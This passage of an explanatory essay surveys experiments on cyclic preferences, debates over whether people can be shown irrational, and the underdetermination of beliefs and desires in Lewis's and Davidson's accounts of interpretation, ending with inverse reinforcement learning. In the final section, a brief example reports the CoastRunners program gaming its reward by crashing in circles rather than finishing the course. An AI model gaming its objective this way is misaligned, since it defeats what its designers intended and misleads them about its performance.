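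A violation of weak stochastic transitivity may only mean that someone is like Jim's advisor, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the mixture model instead. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in the table above, so the model limits the sum of their frequencies to 4. Subject 1's frequencies add up to 4.1, and the excess could easily be due to chance. Only subject 3 clearly violates the model. He took a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, which gives a sum of 0.6 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.35, when the model allows at most 1.

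They add that one significant failure may be due to chance, since Tversky began with eighteen people and about one in twenty will fail such a test by luck. This is a reasonable point about how common cycles are, but it weakens the evidence about subject 3 less. Tversky picked him out in the preliminary session and then tested him on fresh choices, and his result would occur by luck only about one time in a hundred.

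The researchers then repeated the experiment at the University of Illinois with eighteen unselected students. Each student made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each pair appeared twenty times. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, and did so with both sets of money gambles but not with the other prizes. Of the 54 sets of results, 23 fit the model perfectly.

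The test was demanding. When the researchers simulated 1,000 people whose choice frequencies the model rules out, the test detected 77% of them, and none of the simulated results fit the model perfectly by chance.

But someone can pass without having any preferences. If a student tossed a coin for every answer, all her frequencies would be about 50%, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is comfortably between 0 and 1. The mixture model would describe her as having a perfectly consistent ranking that changed at random each time she was asked. So the results are good evidence against persistent cycles, but they don't show that the students had settled preferences. (The researchers did try to discourage coin-tossing by including extra questions in which one gamble was obviously better.)

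### Birnbaum's objections

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that Tversky's evidence is weak, but he thinks the mixture test is looking at the wrong thing. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines asking two people all three questions in each of 100 sessions:

| Answers in one session | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the ranking a, b, c | 33 | 0 |
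| Fit the ranking b, c, a | 34 | 0 |
| Fit the ranking c, a, b | 33 | 0 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 |
| b over a, c over b, a over c | 0 | 34 |

Both people choose a over b, b over c and c over a about two thirds of the time, and their choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality. But the first person's choices are consistent within every session, while the second's never are. We can tell the two apart only if we keep each session's answers together, and Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that allows this.

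This matters for Jim's advisor too. Three equally frequent rankings can explain her choices, but so can one cycle two thirds of the time and the reverse cycle the other third. We therefore can't tell from the frequencies alone whether she is consistent.

Birnbaum also disputes the statistical test's assumption that each answer is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture. He compared every repetition in the Illinois data with every other and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers were less alike the further apart in time they were. The students' preferences seem to have drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answer that Birnbaum's tests have unknown error rates and give different results when repeated on the same person. Birnbaum has since found the same pattern in 21 of 22 people in his own experiment, which makes drift hard to dismiss. Drift alone can't cause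 violations of the triangle inequality if the questions are spread evenly over the experiment, but it makes it harder to tell which violations are significant.

His third complaint is that the mixture model allows for no mistakes. If you lift two gold coins, one of 100 grams and one of 105, you will mistake the lighter one for the heavier about 20% of the time, but nobody would conclude from this that you prefer less gold.

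### Separating preferences from slips

Birnbaum prefers a "true and error" model. In this model, a person has one set of true preferences, transitive or not, throughout a short session, and makes random errors in expressing them. Her true preferences may change between sessions.

To tell slips from preferences, the experimenter asks each question twice in the same session. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers a to b in a given session, and e the probability that she slips on that question. The chance that she answers a both times is

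p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

because either she prefers a and makes no slips, or she prefers b and slips twice. The chance that her two answers disagree is 2e(1 − e), which doesn't depend on what she prefers. So if she contradicts herself in 18% of sessions, she slips 10% of the time, and we can work out p from the rest of her answers.

We can then look for cycles that occur twice in one session. Someone who truly ranks the options a, b, c and slips 10% of the time will choose a over b, b over c and c over a twice running in fewer than 1% of sessions, compared with about 53% for someone who truly has that cycle. If a person repeats a cycle within a few minutes, session after session, and far more often than their slip rate would predict, that is a fairly clear answer to Davidson, who doubted that we could say what should convince us of a cycle.

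With this method, Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez tested 327 people on gambles like Tversky's, with prizes a hundred times as large. They estimated that about 1% had truly intransitive preferences in the three choices they examined. Most people preferred the better chance of winning.

Birnbaum did find one student in the Illinois data whose usual choices formed a cycle. The student, who had passed the mixture test, chose c over b 80% of the time, d over c 85%, e over d 90% and b over e 80%, and made all four of these choices in 12 of the 20 repetitions. Birnbaum is cautious about this result because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, and one of them might show a cycle by chance.

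### More recent evidence

Later researchers have had more success in producing cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on the same principle as dice that beat one another in a circle. One trio, with three equally likely prizes in each lottery, was:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. For some lotteries, cycles were the most common pattern. When Birnbaum reanalyzed the 100 volunteers' choices with his own model, he estimated that 11% of the true preference patterns were cycles of this kind and another 18% were cycles in the opposite direction,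 which nobody had predicted.

He then used lotteries of this kind to test the 22 people in his 30-session experiment. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences during the study, so some of the variation that looks like incoherence was probably people changing their minds.

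Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's data on his gambles with four replications, for 116 people in all. They tested a version of a model Tversky had proposed, in which people weigh the differences between options against each other, and a big advantage can count for more than the sum of several small ones. Suppose that, for the renter, one step up in size is worth 1 point and two steps are worth 2, while saving $200 is worth half a point and saving $400 is worth 3. She chooses the large house over the medium one (1 against 0.5) and the medium over the small (1 against 0.5), but the small over the large (3 against 2).

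A person can weigh every difference between the options and still have cyclic preferences. Tversky proved that when options differ in three or more respects, people who choose by weighing the differences are guaranteed to have transitive preferences only if they value every difference in strict proportion to its size.

For 35% of the 116 people, the evidence favored a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity. For 23%, it favored one that also violates the triangle inequality. These figures aren't estimates for the general public, because Tversky and one of the replicators selected people who seemed likely to have cycles. That selection raises the figures, but 26 of the 116 were screened out and never fully tested, which lowers them. The standard of evidence was also rather low, since the researchers counted a model as strongly supported if it made the data three times as probable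 as a model that allows any frequencies.

Their most convincing result comes from four of the studies, in which they used one set of each person's choices to predict whether that person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 did, compared with 5 of the 31 they expected not to. Random slips in one set of choices would not predict cycles in another.

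Response times offer another way to test whether cycles come from slips. We tend to decide slowly when we are nearly indifferent, which is also when a slip is most likely to make us choose the option we like less. So if slips caused the cycles, most cycles should include a slow choice. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) tested this on two existing datasets. In one, people violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles, and in just over half of those violations every choice was fast by that person's own standards. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%.

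They then give a stricter method and conclude that no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can explain all the cycles they found, a stronger claim than anyone had made from choice frequencies alone. But the method replaces assumptions about the form of the noise with the assumption that people always decide more slowly when they care less about the difference between the options, which a skeptic could still question.

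The evidence for intransitive preferences is mixed. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each person's attitudes, then designed choices that should have produced cycles in that person. They found only a few, and a theory with transitive preferences predicted people's choices better than the theories that had guided the design.

This evidence suggests that some people's preferences among some carefully designed options really are cyclic, but that most people's, most of the time, are not. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people have cyclic preferences, because the number depends heavily on which gambles they are offered.

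### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, thought that no result of this kind could count against human rationality. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he argues that we get our standards of good reasoning from ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases, which we organize into a consistent system. So if a proposed rule conflicted with what everyone thought on reflection, we would have no grounds for accepting it.

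But a psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, or their competence, has to start from the same intuitions. Cohen compares this with grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English from what native speakers find acceptable, so it makes no sense to suggest that all native speakers have the rules wrong. Speakers can still produce ungrammatical sentences when tired or distracted, but those are errors of performance. Likewise, Cohen argues, experiments can show that people make mistakes in applying their competence, that they haven't learned some statistics, or that the experimenter has judged them by the wrong standard, but not that the competence itself is faulty.

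Most of Tversky's students, for example, thought that people's preferences ought to be transitive, so Cohen could say that transitivity is part of their competence and that their cycles were errors of performance. If they had all defended their cycles on reflection, he could still have called them rational by saying that transitivity was the wrong standard.

The cycles don't look much like lapses. Grigoriadou (2009), in *A Momentary Lapse Of Reason*, describes performance errors as mere mistakes caused by things like lack of sleep, and competence errors as systematic violations of the norms. On those definitions, cycles that researchers can predict count as competence errors. Cohen's answer was that there are cognitive illusions as well as visual ones. Nearly everyone misjudges the same lines in the same way, and we don't conclude that they can't see. This is a good comparison, but if "performance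 error" covers a pattern of choice that Tversky's gamblers kept up for five weeks, it is not clear what the category would exclude.

The other difficulty with Cohen's account of standards is that what most people find intuitive can't alone settle which rules of reasoning are right. Many people expect a coin that has come up heads five times to come up tails next, and some will stand by this after thinking it over, but that doesn't make them right. We also judge rules of reasoning by whether they work and by what people who have studied the subject conclude.

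In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett distinguish weaker and stronger versions of the principle of charity. A weak version warns us not to assume in advance that people are irrational, while the strongest forbids us ever to conclude that they are. They argue that strong versions would make it harder to understand what people do and to help them do it better, because we can't correct a mistake that we refuse to recognize. They defend a moderate version that evidence can override, under which we should not call people irrational until we have a well-supported account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.

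This rule is sensible, and it is stricter than counting cycles. Tversky tried to meet it with his account of people who ignore small differences in chance, but that account may well be wrong. Birnbaum reports an experiment in which 95% of people preferred a gamble with prizes of $4.25 and $3.25 to one with prizes of $7.25 and $1.25 when the larger prize had a 5% chance in both. When it had a 95% chance in both, only 7% did. Someone who compares gambles one feature at a time should ignore a chance that is the same in both, so changing it should have made no difference. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles arise because two nearly equal discs look identical.

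If he is right, a charitable interpreter could say that Tversky's students chose sensibly given what they saw. But the incoherence would then be in their perceptions instead of their preferences, because they would have seen a and b as equally likely to win, b and c as equally likely, and so on down to e, while seeing a as clearly worse than e.

### What a Davidsonian can accept

Davidson required only that people mostly conform to their own norms, so he doesn't need Cohen's conclusion. He can accept Thagard and Nisbett's rule for particular cases, including any particular preference cycle. He would disagree with them only if they thought evidence could override charity in all cases at once.

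Tversky's subject 3 is about as good an example of a real cycle as the older experiments provide. Eight of his ten majority choices fit the ranking a, b, c, d, e, which is weak evidence of coherence, because almost anyone choosing at random would do as well. But he chose d over e all twenty times, which someone choosing at random would do about once in a million attempts. He turned up every week, understood that he was playing for money, and chose in a pattern that Tversky had predicted. We have good reason to think that he knew what he was choosing and wanted to win. His cycle is a local failure in someone who otherwise makes sense, so a Davidsonian can accept it as readily as anyone else.

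The same goes for the seven people in Birnbaum's experiment and for the people whose cycles Ranyard and colleagues predicted. These results do count against the stronger thesis that nobody can observe even one violation of transitivity. To keep that thesis, we would have to explain away every one of these cycles.

None of the experiments has found a person whose preferences are incoherent throughout, but it is hard to see how an experiment could. A volunteer who had hundreds of conflicting preferences, and whose choices came out at 50% on every question, would pass the mixture test. Birnbaum's model requires the error rate e to be less than one half, so it cannot describe someone who gets her own preferences wrong more often than right. Most experimenters would decide that she was indifferent or wasn't paying attention, and Davidson would say that they had no alternative. But the absence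 of such people from the published results is no evidence that he was right, because the experimenters would have recorded them as noise.

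## Whether coherence is enough to fix what someone wants

Suppose an experimenter finds a volunteer who makes no slips, never changes her mind, and has no cycles in her preferences. She is about as coherent as Davidson's interpreter could ask for. Does her coherence settle what she wants and believes, or would several different answers fit her equally well?

Davidson and the Princeton philosopher David Lewis both described how an interpreter could work out what someone wants, but they started from different evidence.

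### Lewis's version: starting from all the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, where each of his particles is, and what he would do if things were different. From these facts we have to work out what he believes and wants, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

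Lewis uses this imaginary task to dramatize a question about what depends on what: "how do the facts determine these facts?" He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant.

Six principles, all taken from common sense, are supposed to connect the physics to the mind:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for the life he has had. If we had seen only what he has seen, we might have made his mistakes.
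- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could move at a given moment, he moves in the way that has the highest expected utility for him.
- Truthfulness: if one of Karl's sentences means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid uttering it when there is no lion, and he expects the same of the people he talks to.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
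- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason to deceive us, the things he is disposed to say reveal what he believes.
- Triangle: Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Of Lewis's principles, only Rationalization uses decision theory, which he regards as the core of our common-sense understanding of people. He applies it to raw physical movements. We can start from the path Karl's fingers follow, which is a physical fact, but not from the description of him as signing a check, which already involves his intentions.

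Lewis would first look for beliefs and desires that fit the evidence Karl has had and make sense of everything he does, treating Karl's speech as just more movement. Next he would work out what Karl's sentences mean from what Karl wants and expects when he talks. Finally, he would put Karl's attitudes into Karl's own words. If the steps turned out to be inseparable, Lewis's imaginary interpreter could try every complete solution and keep the ones that satisfied all six principles.

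Lewis contrasts this with a method modeled on Davidson's early work, which starts from the sentences Karl believes and solves for his beliefs and meanings together. Lewis thought this method relied too much on language and wasted the evidence of what Karl does without speaking.

### Davidson's version: starting from preferences among sentences

By 1980 Davidson had a version of his theory that included desires. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", his only evidence at the start is which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. We don't yet know what either sentence means, but we can see what events cause her to prefer one to the other.

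Davidson picks this attitude because it depends on what her sentences mean, what she believes and what she wants, and he wants to find out all three. Ramsey's method doesn't work at this stage because it involves asking her about gambles, and we can't tell that a sentence describes a gamble until we understand much of her language.

So Davidson turns to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, which has no gambles. A person has a probability for each proposition and also a desirability, which we can think of as how welcome it would be as news. If A and B can't both be true, then

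des(A or B) = [p(A) · des(A) + p(B) · des(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)]

The desirability of "A or B" to a person is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. "A or not A" is bound to be true, so it is no news, and we can set its desirability at zero. If A is good news, "not A" must therefore be bad news.

Davidson uses this fact to get into the speaker's language. Suppose she has some expression, which we can write as "|", that joins two sentences into a longer one. We want to know whether it means "not both". If it does, then s|s means "not s", and the ungainly sentence

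(t|u)|((t|u)|(t|u))

means that "t|u" and its negation are not both true, which is no news to anybody. So whenever she prefers s to the long sentence, she should not also prefer s|s to it, and whenever she prefers the long sentence to s, she should not also prefer it to s|s. According to Davidson, if her preferences follow this pattern for all sentences, and she isn't indifferent among all the sentences of the form s|s, then "|" can only mean "not both". (If it meant "neither … nor", the long sentence would be a contradiction, and contradictions have no place in Jeffrey's ranking.)

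"Not both" is enough to define the other connectives. "Not s" is s|s, "s and t" is (s|t)|(s|t), and "s or t" is (s|s)|(t|t). Once we can recognize negation, we can get probabilities from desirabilities. Since s and "not s" must average out at zero,

p(s) = −des(not s) / [des(s) − des(not s)]

If hearing that s is true would please someone slightly and hearing that it is false would upset her a lot, she must already have thought that s was likely.

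We still haven't translated a complete sentence. To do that, Davidson looks at what affects the probabilities the speaker gives to sentences. If she gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, we can tentatively take the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further removed from observation, we look at which sentences she counts as evidence for which others. Davidson wanted to show only that an interpreter could in principle recover beliefs, desires and meanings together, without assuming any of them at the start.

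### Two readings of the same preferences

The trouble starts with the probabilities. Imagine a woman with a vegetable garden who would like it to rain tomorrow. Here are two readings of her:

| | Probability (40% reading) | Desirability (40% reading) | Probability (60% reading) | Desirability (60% reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| It stays dry | 0.6 | −2/3 | 0.4 | −1 |

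Both readings obey Jeffrey's rule, because 0.4 · 1 − 0.6 · 2/3 = 0 and 0.6 · 2/3 − 0.4 · 1 = 0. On both, she prefers news of rain to no news, and no news to news of a dry day. But she expects a dry day on the 40% reading and rain on the 60% reading.

This could look like a trick that works only because there is so little to fit. So suppose she is also waiting for a tax refund in the mail:

| | Probability (40% reading) | Desirability (40% reading) | Probability (60% reading) | Desirability (60% reading) |
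|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, refund | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Rain, no refund | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Dry, refund | 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.275 | −0.18 |
| Dry, no refund | 0.3 | −1.17 | 0.125 | −2.8 |

We can make fifteen different propositions by joining these four possibilities with "or", and both readings rank all fifteen in the same order, with the same ties. For example, "the refund arrives" and "it rains and the refund doesn't arrive" both have a desirability of 0.5 on the 40% reading and 0.4 on the 60% reading.

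There is a general recipe for this, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out. Take any reading that fits, choose a positive number a and another number c, and let

p′(A) = p(A) · (1 + c · des(A))

des′(A) = a · des(A) / (1 + c · des(A))

The new reading fits exactly as well, provided that 1 + c · des(A) is positive for every proposition A. Changing a only changes the unit of desirability. Changing c changes the probabilities and makes offsetting changes to the desirabilities. Setting a = 1 and c = 1/2 gives our 60% reading. The order never changes, because x/(1 + cx) increases with x. In the gardener's case, c can be anything between −2/3 and 6/7, so the chance she gives to rain could be anywhere from about 13% to 74%.

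*Probability is real and value is complex* represents such changes as rotations. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length shows its probability and whose slope shows its desirability. Turning all the arrows by the same small angle changes the probabilities, but the steepest arrow remains the steepest.

The full theorem, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, requires a set of propositions in which every proposition divides into more specific ones without end, so four possibilities are too few. For example, "It rains" divides into rain before noon and rain only after noon. In such a set, the recipe gives every reading that fits. A small set like the gardener's allows even more readings. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that any two different probability functions on a set this rich must rank at least one pair of propositions differently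 by likelihood. So if her preferences don't fully settle her probabilities, they also don't settle some of her opinions about which propositions are likelier than others.

*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, overstates how many propositions can change places in this way. It claims that almost any two logically independent propositions can. Its example is Karla, who would like to have a successful career while it snows in London, or a successful career while it snows in Copenhagen. But if she would welcome both equally, the recipe multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

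Broome describes how we could find out which it is. Suppose A and B are equally good news, with a desirability of 1, and can't both be true. We then combine each with the same neutral possibility C, using "or". If A and C each have a probability of 0.2, "A or C" has a desirability of 0.5. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of 0.6. She will prefer "B or C", which shows that she thinks B is more likely than A. So Jeffrey's theory does settle which of two equally welcome things a person thinks is more likely, but it can fail to do so when she wants one more than the other, as the gardener does.

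The problem disappears for someone whose desirabilities have no limit in either direction, because 1 + c · des(A) will then be negative for some proposition unless c is zero, so only one probability function fits. But it would be strange if only people with limitless desires could have definite beliefs. Broome also remarks that such preferences are hard to describe in ordinary terms. It isn't enough that for every prospect there is a better one and a worse one.

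For Davidson, the problem affects meanings as well as beliefs. Suppose we count the gardener as holding a sentence true if she gives it a probability above one half. She then holds true her sentence about rain if we read her as 60% confident of rain, but her sentence about a dry day if we read her as 40% confident. Davidson's interpreter looks for translations on which most of the sentences she holds true are true. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, he will favor different translations depending on which probabilities he began with.

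### Would a better theorem help?

Other representation theorems do deliver a single probability function. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem either leaves a person's beliefs underdetermined, sets conditions that real agents don't meet, or requires information that an interpreter can't have.

Jeffrey's theorem leaves beliefs underdetermined. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the best-known one that doesn't, assumes too much. It assumes that a person has preferences among all sorts of imaginary acts, including acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. Suppose Karla thinks there is a small chance that a meteorite will wipe out humanity. She would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite hits or humanity goes on for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and it is hard to believe that she needs an opinion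 about it to have opinions about anything else.

The philosopher James Joyce gets a single probability function by supplementing Jeffrey's theory with facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in. This would settle the gardener's case, but only by assuming what we were trying to find out. Joyce denies that we can derive these facts from preferences.

Richard Bradley adds preferences among "if" sentences, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Offering Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer would show which dinner she prefers, but no choice of dinners would reveal which "if" sentence she would rather have true. Davidson's interpreter could show her the sentences themselves, but his method for finding the connectives won't find this kind of "if", because it can't be defined in terms of "not both".

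Hattiangadi and Stefánsson credit Wlodek Rabinowicz with raising another problem, this one particular to Davidson. Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences, so it isn't clear that Davidson can replace the propositions with sentences and still use the theorem.

This survey of existing theorems doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept this, although they think it would be foolhardy to expect one. A theorem's assumptions about people have to be weak enough to hold for everyone who has a mind, yet strong enough to yield only one answer.

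The trilemma is more damaging to Davidson than to Lewis, who had five principles besides Rationalization. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that Charity can't help Lewis at the start, because to judge whether Karl's beliefs suit his evidence, we would need to know how he understood that evidence and what he believed before he got it. This would be a good objection if Lewis had to find Karl's beliefs one at a time, but his interpreter can try out complete sets of beliefs and desires, including earlier beliefs, and reject those that don't satisfy all six principles.

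### Fitting a description and having a mind

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) raise an objection that would apply even if exactly one reading fitted. A theorem can show that we may represent someone as having certain probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't follow that she has them. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't human.

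In their other example, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences don't change. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. If we infer his beliefs and desires from his preferences, we will attribute to him the ones he had before the blow.

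An interpretationist will deny that this could happen. If Holmes still does everything the old Holmes would have done, it is hard to see how he could have Moriarty's desires. Meacham and Weisberg expect this reply and answer that it relies on an extra claim about what beliefs and desires are. That claim is interpretationism, and they are right that no theorem supplies it.

They also argue that the extra claim fits real people badly, because beliefs and desires affect much more than preferences. They are also tied to emotions such as fear and anger, which can interfere with preferences. Plenty of people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Another example is a shopper who drives across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but won't do it to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We could interpret her as coherent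 by attributing to her a passion for bargains in groceries. But if we do that every time, her "utility" is just what remains of her preferences after we take out her beliefs, and it has little to do with what she wants.

This is a fair warning against inferring beliefs and desires from choices alone. It counts less against Lewis, because his principle of Charity also considers Karl's evidence, and Truthfulness and Manifestation consider what Karl says. If someone says that cockroaches are harmless and has every reason to believe it, she probably does believe it, even if she avoids them.

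### Is the leftover uncertainty harmless?

Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory leaves room for different probabilities, and he welcomed this. He already expected that we could change the meanings we attribute to someone if we compensated by changing the beliefs we attribute to her. He thought this no more troubling than being able to give a weight in grams or ounces.

Some differences between readings are only differences of scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* starts with a person whose preferences fit only one probability function, and then multiplies all her probabilities by ten. Her expected utilities go up tenfold and every preference stays the same, so nobody would conclude that she is more confident than we thought.

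Switching from grams to ounces never changes which of two stones is heavier, but the gardener's 40% and 60% readings differ over whether she expects rain. If we ask her whether to bring an umbrella, she will presumably have an answer.

Davidson could say that if nothing she might do or say would distinguish the two readings, there is no fact about which is right. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* makes the milder claim that Jeffrey's framework has some imprecision built into it. This seems right for someone with only a hazy idea of tomorrow's weather, but most people's opinions about the weather aren't so hazy that any figure from 13% to 74% would describe them equally well.

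If someone proved that two quite different solutions satisfied every principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this his credo, but it is weak as an argument. He did allow that Karl's desires might be indeterminate if no solution satisfied all the principles and we had to compromise, as we might with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

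In the gardener's case, though, it isn't hard to find another constraint. On the 40% reading, getting the refund makes her day better by 1 whether or not it rains. On the 60% reading, the refund makes a wet day better by 0.46 and a dry day better by 2.62. She might have some reason to want money so much more in dry weather, but we would need to hear it. On the 60% reading, she also believes that the weather and the mail are connected. She gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the refund 0.625, so if she thought they were unrelated, she would give both together 0.375, but she gives them 0.35.

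If we assume either that the refund is worth the same to her in any weather or that she thinks the weather has nothing to do with the mail, then c must be zero. Her probabilities are then those of the 40% reading, and only the unit of desirability is left to choose.

Ramsey's method also relies on the assumption that a prize is worth the same to someone however she wins it. Without that assumption, the method has the gardener's problem too. Someone who is indifferent between winning $11 if E happens and winning $11 if it doesn't might think E is 80% likely and value the $11 four times as much if E doesn't happen. Of the alternatives listed in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, this is the one that can reverse which of two events a person thinks is more likely.

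These assumptions are sensible, but they aren't coherence axioms. A woman who cares about money only in fine weather is unusual, but her preferences may be coherent.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that the philosopher Robert Williams noticed that decision theory can't rule out "bubble" interpretations, on which a person hardly believes in anything outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it either. Suppose a man mails a letter to his sister. On a bubble interpretation, he wants the letter to drop into the mailbox and has no interest in what happens to it afterward. We can make this interpretation as coherent as we like, and it will fit what he does at the mailbox.

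Williams's remedy is to look for substantive rationality, or responsiveness to reasons, as well as coherence. Among the interpretations that fit, the right one is whichever has the person doing best at believing what she has reason to believe and wanting what she has reason to want. The man has plenty of evidence that his sister exists and good reason to care whether she hears from him, so the bubble interpretation is wrong. The 60% reading of the gardener is wrong too, unless she has evidence about mail carriers that we lack.

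Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that people's attitudes remain underdetermined even if interpreters must also assume that people largely want what there is reason to want. And because people disagree about what there is reason to want, charitable interpreters with different values could attribute different preferences to the same person. Lewis saw this difficulty in his own principle of Charity and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Perhaps not, but this assumption goes well beyond coherence. Davidson argued that we can't have attitudes unless they largely fit together, and it would take a different argument to show that they must also be largely reasonable.

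### When the interpreter is a machine

Engineers face a practical version of this problem. A robot built to help someone needs information about what she wants, and writing down her goals by hand is risky. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a program meant to finish the course learned to score higher by crashing around in circles.

One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals by watching what she does. It represents the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. In the earliest work, from around 2000, researchers assumed that people act optimally, and looked for a reward function that would make the observed behavior the best available. From 2008, many of them assumed instead that people are "noisily rational", so that

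chance of choosing A = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where R(A) and R(B) are the values of two options. If someone picks the large house over the small one 88% of the time, the machine infers that the large house is worth about 2 units more to her.

This works well for people whose mistakes are random, but many mistakes aren't. Under this model, a man who always leaves too late for the airport would seem to want to miss his flights. Some researchers dealt with this by building particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without being told in advance which mistakes people make.

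They divide a person into her reward function and a "planner", meaning any procedure that turns a reward function into behavior. All her rationality and biases belong to the planner. They then give the machine a huge advantage, a complete description of what she would do in every possible situation. The machine must still work out which planner and which reward function produced this behavior.

Take a renter with no cycles, who always picks the largest house on offer. Here are three accounts of her:

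| Account | Reward for large, medium, small | How she chooses | Takes from all three | Takes from medium and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0, −1 | Picks the highest reward | large | medium |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0, 1 | Picks the lowest reward | large | medium |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Picks the largest house out of habit | large | medium |

On the anti-rational account, she wants a small house and always makes the choice least likely to get her one. The machine can already predict every choice she could make, and all three accounts imply those same choices, so watching her for longer or offering her more houses would not show which account is right.

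Her behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, because whatever goals we attribute to her, at least one planner would produce that behavior, namely the one that ignores her goals. This matters once the machine starts to act for her, because if it uses the anti-rational account, it will rent her the small house. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behavior makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

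Preferring the simplest account that fits, as scientists often do, gives us little reason to reject the anti-rational account as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function. We can turn the rational account into the anti-rational one by adding a minus sign to each, which makes the program only slightly longer. If we had started with the anti-rational account, the same two minus signs would have given us the rational one.

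Simplicity may even count against the truth. Any complete account of the renter lets us work out her behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behavior. The indifferent account is barely longer than that description, since it adds only that she wants nothing. A realistic account has to include what she wants and how much each of her biases distorts her choices. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include details like that.

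Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last argument only as a conjecture, because nobody has an exact definition of a realistic account. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is one character long. But the argument from the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it alone shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their exact opposites.

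Davidson would have rejected the anti-rational account, because if someone reliably does whatever would least satisfy a supposed desire, we have no grounds for saying she has it. The principle of charity is therefore one solution to the problem. It is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that a machine can't get from observation alone.

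But if the machine relies only on charity, it will go wrong in the other direction. It can always interpret a person as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what she does. This account is nearly as simple as any account can be, and it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. The man at the airport would have wanted to miss his plane, and a job candidate who ticked the wrong box would have wanted the job he ticked. To find the mistakes, the machine also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, for instance that they don't usually buy plane tickets in the hope of missing the flight. Williams adds this kind of assumption to coherence, and the machine needs it for the same reason.

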